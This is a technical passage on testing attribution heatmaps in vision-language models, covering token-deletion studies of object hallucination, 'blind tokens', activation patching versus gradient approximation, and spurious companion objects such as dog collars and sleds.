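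The results on detecting false objects give some evidence against the possibility that these objects are more fragile because the model was less sure of them to begin with. On the same photographs, a score based on the model's uncertainty separated real from false objects no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.51, while disappearance after deletion reached 0.78.

A zero vector is also unlike any real token, so the replacement itself might disturb the model. Che and colleagues compared four replacements:

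| Replacement for the five tokens | False objects removed | Descriptions left with no false object |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of all visual tokens | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| A random visual token from the image | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| A neighbouring visual token | 61.3% | 55.2% |

Most false objects disappear even when an ordinary token replaces the original, so the effect doesn't depend on the zero vector. The neighbouring token may do worst because it often shows part of the same object. But results vary by 13 points depending on the replacement, so a deletion figure is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the missing patch.

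They also compared deleting the tokens with blanking out the corresponding patches of the image. The two tests can give different results because a token can carry information from other parts of the scene. False objects appeared in 38.8% of captions after deleting tokens and 39.0% after blanking patches, compared with 49.6% without intervention. The errors in these captions therefore seem to depend on what is visible at those locations, and not only on information that the encoder stored there.

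Their automatic method, EAZY, works without human labels. It deletes the most-attended tokens for every object in the first caption and treats the objects that disappear as false. It then restores the other tokens and writes the final caption without those belonging to the false objects. The table shows the error rates on 500 randomly chosen COCO photographs:

| Model | Captions with a false object (%), before → after | False objects among all objects named (%), before → after |
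|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 49.6 → 38.8 | 14.4 → 11.4 |
| Shikra | 55.8 → 26.6 | 15.4 → 8.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 32.8 → 26.8 | 9.1 → 8.3 |

The improvement varies widely between models. Neither rate counts real objects that a caption leaves out. General performance on the MMBench benchmark hardly changed, with LLaVA-1.5's score going from 64.3 to 64.1.

### Do "blind tokens" contradict this?

*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about tokens with high attention. It calls them "blind tokens" and describes them as typically irrelevant to the question. An earlier version of the paper (2024) reports that zeroing these tokens hardly changed LLaVA-1.5's predictions, while zeroing all the other visual tokens often moved the probabilities of "yes" and "no" close to 50:50.

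The two groups selected their tokens differently and tested different outcomes:

| | Che and colleagues | Woo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whose attention counts | The word for a false object | The last position in the text |
| Layers | One middle layer | The layers that attend most to the image |
| Cut-off | A fixed number of tokens | One standard deviation above the mean |
| Outcome | Whether the object disappears from a new caption | Whether the answer's probabilities change |

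The findings are compatible if they concern mostly different tokens, which seems likely. Averaging attention over layers favours sinks, which get high attention for every word. Woo and colleagues observed the same concentration on a few tokens even when every pixel of the image was identical, so it can't depend entirely on visible objects. The attention of "apple" at layer 15 is more specific to that word. Applying Kang and colleagues' sink test to the tokens that EAZY removes would show how many of them are sinks.

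The evidence that blind tokens are irrelevant has a weakness, because deleting them removes fewer tokens than deleting all the others. At most half of the tokens can be more than one standard deviation above the mean, and far fewer are if a few sinks dominate. Deleting the rest removes most of the image, which would damage almost any prediction. Kang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by blocking equal numbers of sinks and random tokens at each layer.

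The threshold can also label tokens "blind" when they carry real evidence. An object on an evenly dim background exceeds the threshold if it covers less than half of the map, by the same arithmetic as for the outlier rule in Single-Instance Causal Debiasing.

Woo and colleagues hypothesise that blind tokens nevertheless contribute to false reports. Their method, AvisC, makes one prediction ℓ from the full image and another, ℓ*, with every token except the blind ones set to zero. It then combines the scores before choosing a word:

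new score = (1 + α) · ℓ − α · ℓ*

For LLaVA-1.5, α is 2.5. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% with the full image and 70% with only the blind tokens. The score for "yes" is then higher than the score for "no" by 0.405 with the full image and by 0.847 with only the blind tokens. The combined difference is 3.5 × 0.405 − 2.5 × 0.847 ≈ −0.70, so the probability of "yes" falls to 33% and the answer changes to "no".

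AvisC reduces false reports, but this doesn't show that the blind tokens caused them. With most of the image missing, the model may predict what usually appears in similar scenes, and the formula subtracts those predictions. An older method that Woo and colleagues use as a baseline subtracts the predictions the model makes when given a distorted image, without identifying any blind tokens.

### When removing a patch changes nothing

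If deleting patches leaves the answer unchanged, that is only weak evidence that they were irrelevant, even when the deletion is well controlled. Che and colleagues replaced the eight tokens that an object's name attended to most, and most real objects stayed in the model's answer, although much of that attention at layer 15 lies on the object itself. The remaining tokens probably still showed enough of the object for the model to recognise it. When the researchers masked the whole region of a real object, the model no longer recognised it.

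Suppose a model can recognise a dog from either of two patches. Removing one patch has no effect because the other remains, so a heatmap built from single deletions would be dark on the dog. Removing both would reveal their importance. Similarly, LLaVA-1.5 can do without its dead tokens and sinks on benchmarks but may still use them when they are available.

According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* instead inserts a patch's internal representation into a neutral visual context to estimate the patch's contribution. In the dog example, inserting either patch would be enough for recognition, so both would get a high score. But if the model needs both patches, inserting only one has no effect, while removing one prevents recognition. Deletion and insertion can therefore give opposite results for the same patch without either being wrong.

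Activation patching replaces an internal vector with one from another run. It needs one forward pass per intervention, according to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026). Testing every visual token of LLaVA-1.5 separately would take 576 passes, plus the runs that supply the original and replacement vectors.

A gradient can approximate all these interventions with two forward passes and one backward pass. For a token with vector x(p) and a replacement x′(p), the estimated change in the word's score y is

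change(p) ≈ ( x′(p) − x(p) ) · ∂y/∂x(p)

The gradient estimate is accurate if the score changes at a steady rate between the two vectors. If the model is so confident that small changes barely affect the score, the gradient is close to zero, and the estimate misses a patch whose complete removal would change the score.

The approximation works much better for some models than for others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with real patching in two models that control robots from images and instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.946. In π0.5, the approximation predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any kind tested, but their effect under real patching was negative. A developer who uses the approximation to judge a heatmap should therefore check at least some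 patches with real interventions.

The result also depends on which tokens are patched. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tests nine multimodal models on images that conflict with what the models expect, with 100 examples for each model. Patching only the last token, the usual practice with text models, left 90% to 98% of the answers unchanged. Patching only the text tokens changed 0% to 2%. The effect came almost entirely from the image tokens, and in three larger models, patching these alone reproduced the full effect. This supports testing heatmaps by intervening on image tokens, but replacing all of them together doesn't show which image patches mattered.

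### When the heatmap should be bright on a dog's collar

A deletion test requires a suspected confounder, and comparing many images can identify one. Hosseini and colleagues used SpurLens to look for objects whose presence makes a model more likely to report a different, target object. In COCO photographs without birds, a bird feeder raised LLaVA-v1.6's rate of falsely reporting a bird by 18.3 percentage points.

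The effect also appears in longer answers. When Hosseini and colleagues prompted Qwen2-VL to describe images in detail, the descriptions falsely mentioned the target in 1.4% of cases without the companion object and 8.8% with it.

In one test, they took photographs of dog sleds, deleted the visual tokens that covered the sled, and asked each model whether the image contained a sled. They ranked the images by a detector's confidence that a collar was present, then compared the top 50 with the bottom 50. Qwen2-VL reported a sled 38 percentage points more often in the top 50, one of their largest gaps for that model. The gap was 32.7 points for Llama-3.2 and 44.7 for LLaVA-v1.6.

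The gap is probably too large to be due to chance. With 50 images in each group, the standard error of the difference is at most about 10 points. Hosseini and colleagues started with 32 candidate objects for each target and reported the one with the largest gap, but chance alone would make the largest of 32 gaps only about 20 points on average.

However, the 38 points apply to photographs from which the researchers had deleted the sled. When the sled was visible, the largest difference in Qwen2-VL's accuracy for any candidate object was 2 points, for goggles rather than a collar. Across all 15 targets in this dataset, the average gap in accuracy was 5.9 points, barely more than the 5.3 points the researchers got by choosing the best of 16 random rankings. The model may need the surroundings only when the sled is missing.

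If the collar led the model to report a sled that isn't in the photograph, a heatmap for that answer should be bright on the collar. A correction that darkened the collar would make the map look better but hide the cause of the error. If the photograph does show a sled, the same brightness could be misleading, because the model might give the same answer without the collar. Whether a patch is a confounder can therefore depend on what else is in the image.

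The comparison between groups doesn't prove that the collar was responsible. A detector finds collars most easily when the dogs are large and close to the camera, and such photographs may also show more of the harness, so the model could be responding to the dogs' size, their closeness or the harness instead. A direct test would be to delete the collar's patches from an image that already lacks the sled, then compare this with deleting the same number of patches elsewhere on the dog. If only deleting the collar lowers the probability of "yes", the heatmap's brightness on the collar is justified.

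For some answers, the heatmap should have no bright region. When Hosseini and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL completely black images, it still reported the target object in 5.5% of cases for COCO objects. Differences between patches of a black image can't be evidence for an object, so any bright spot in the heatmap for such an answer would be misleading, even if deleting the token at that spot changed the model's output.
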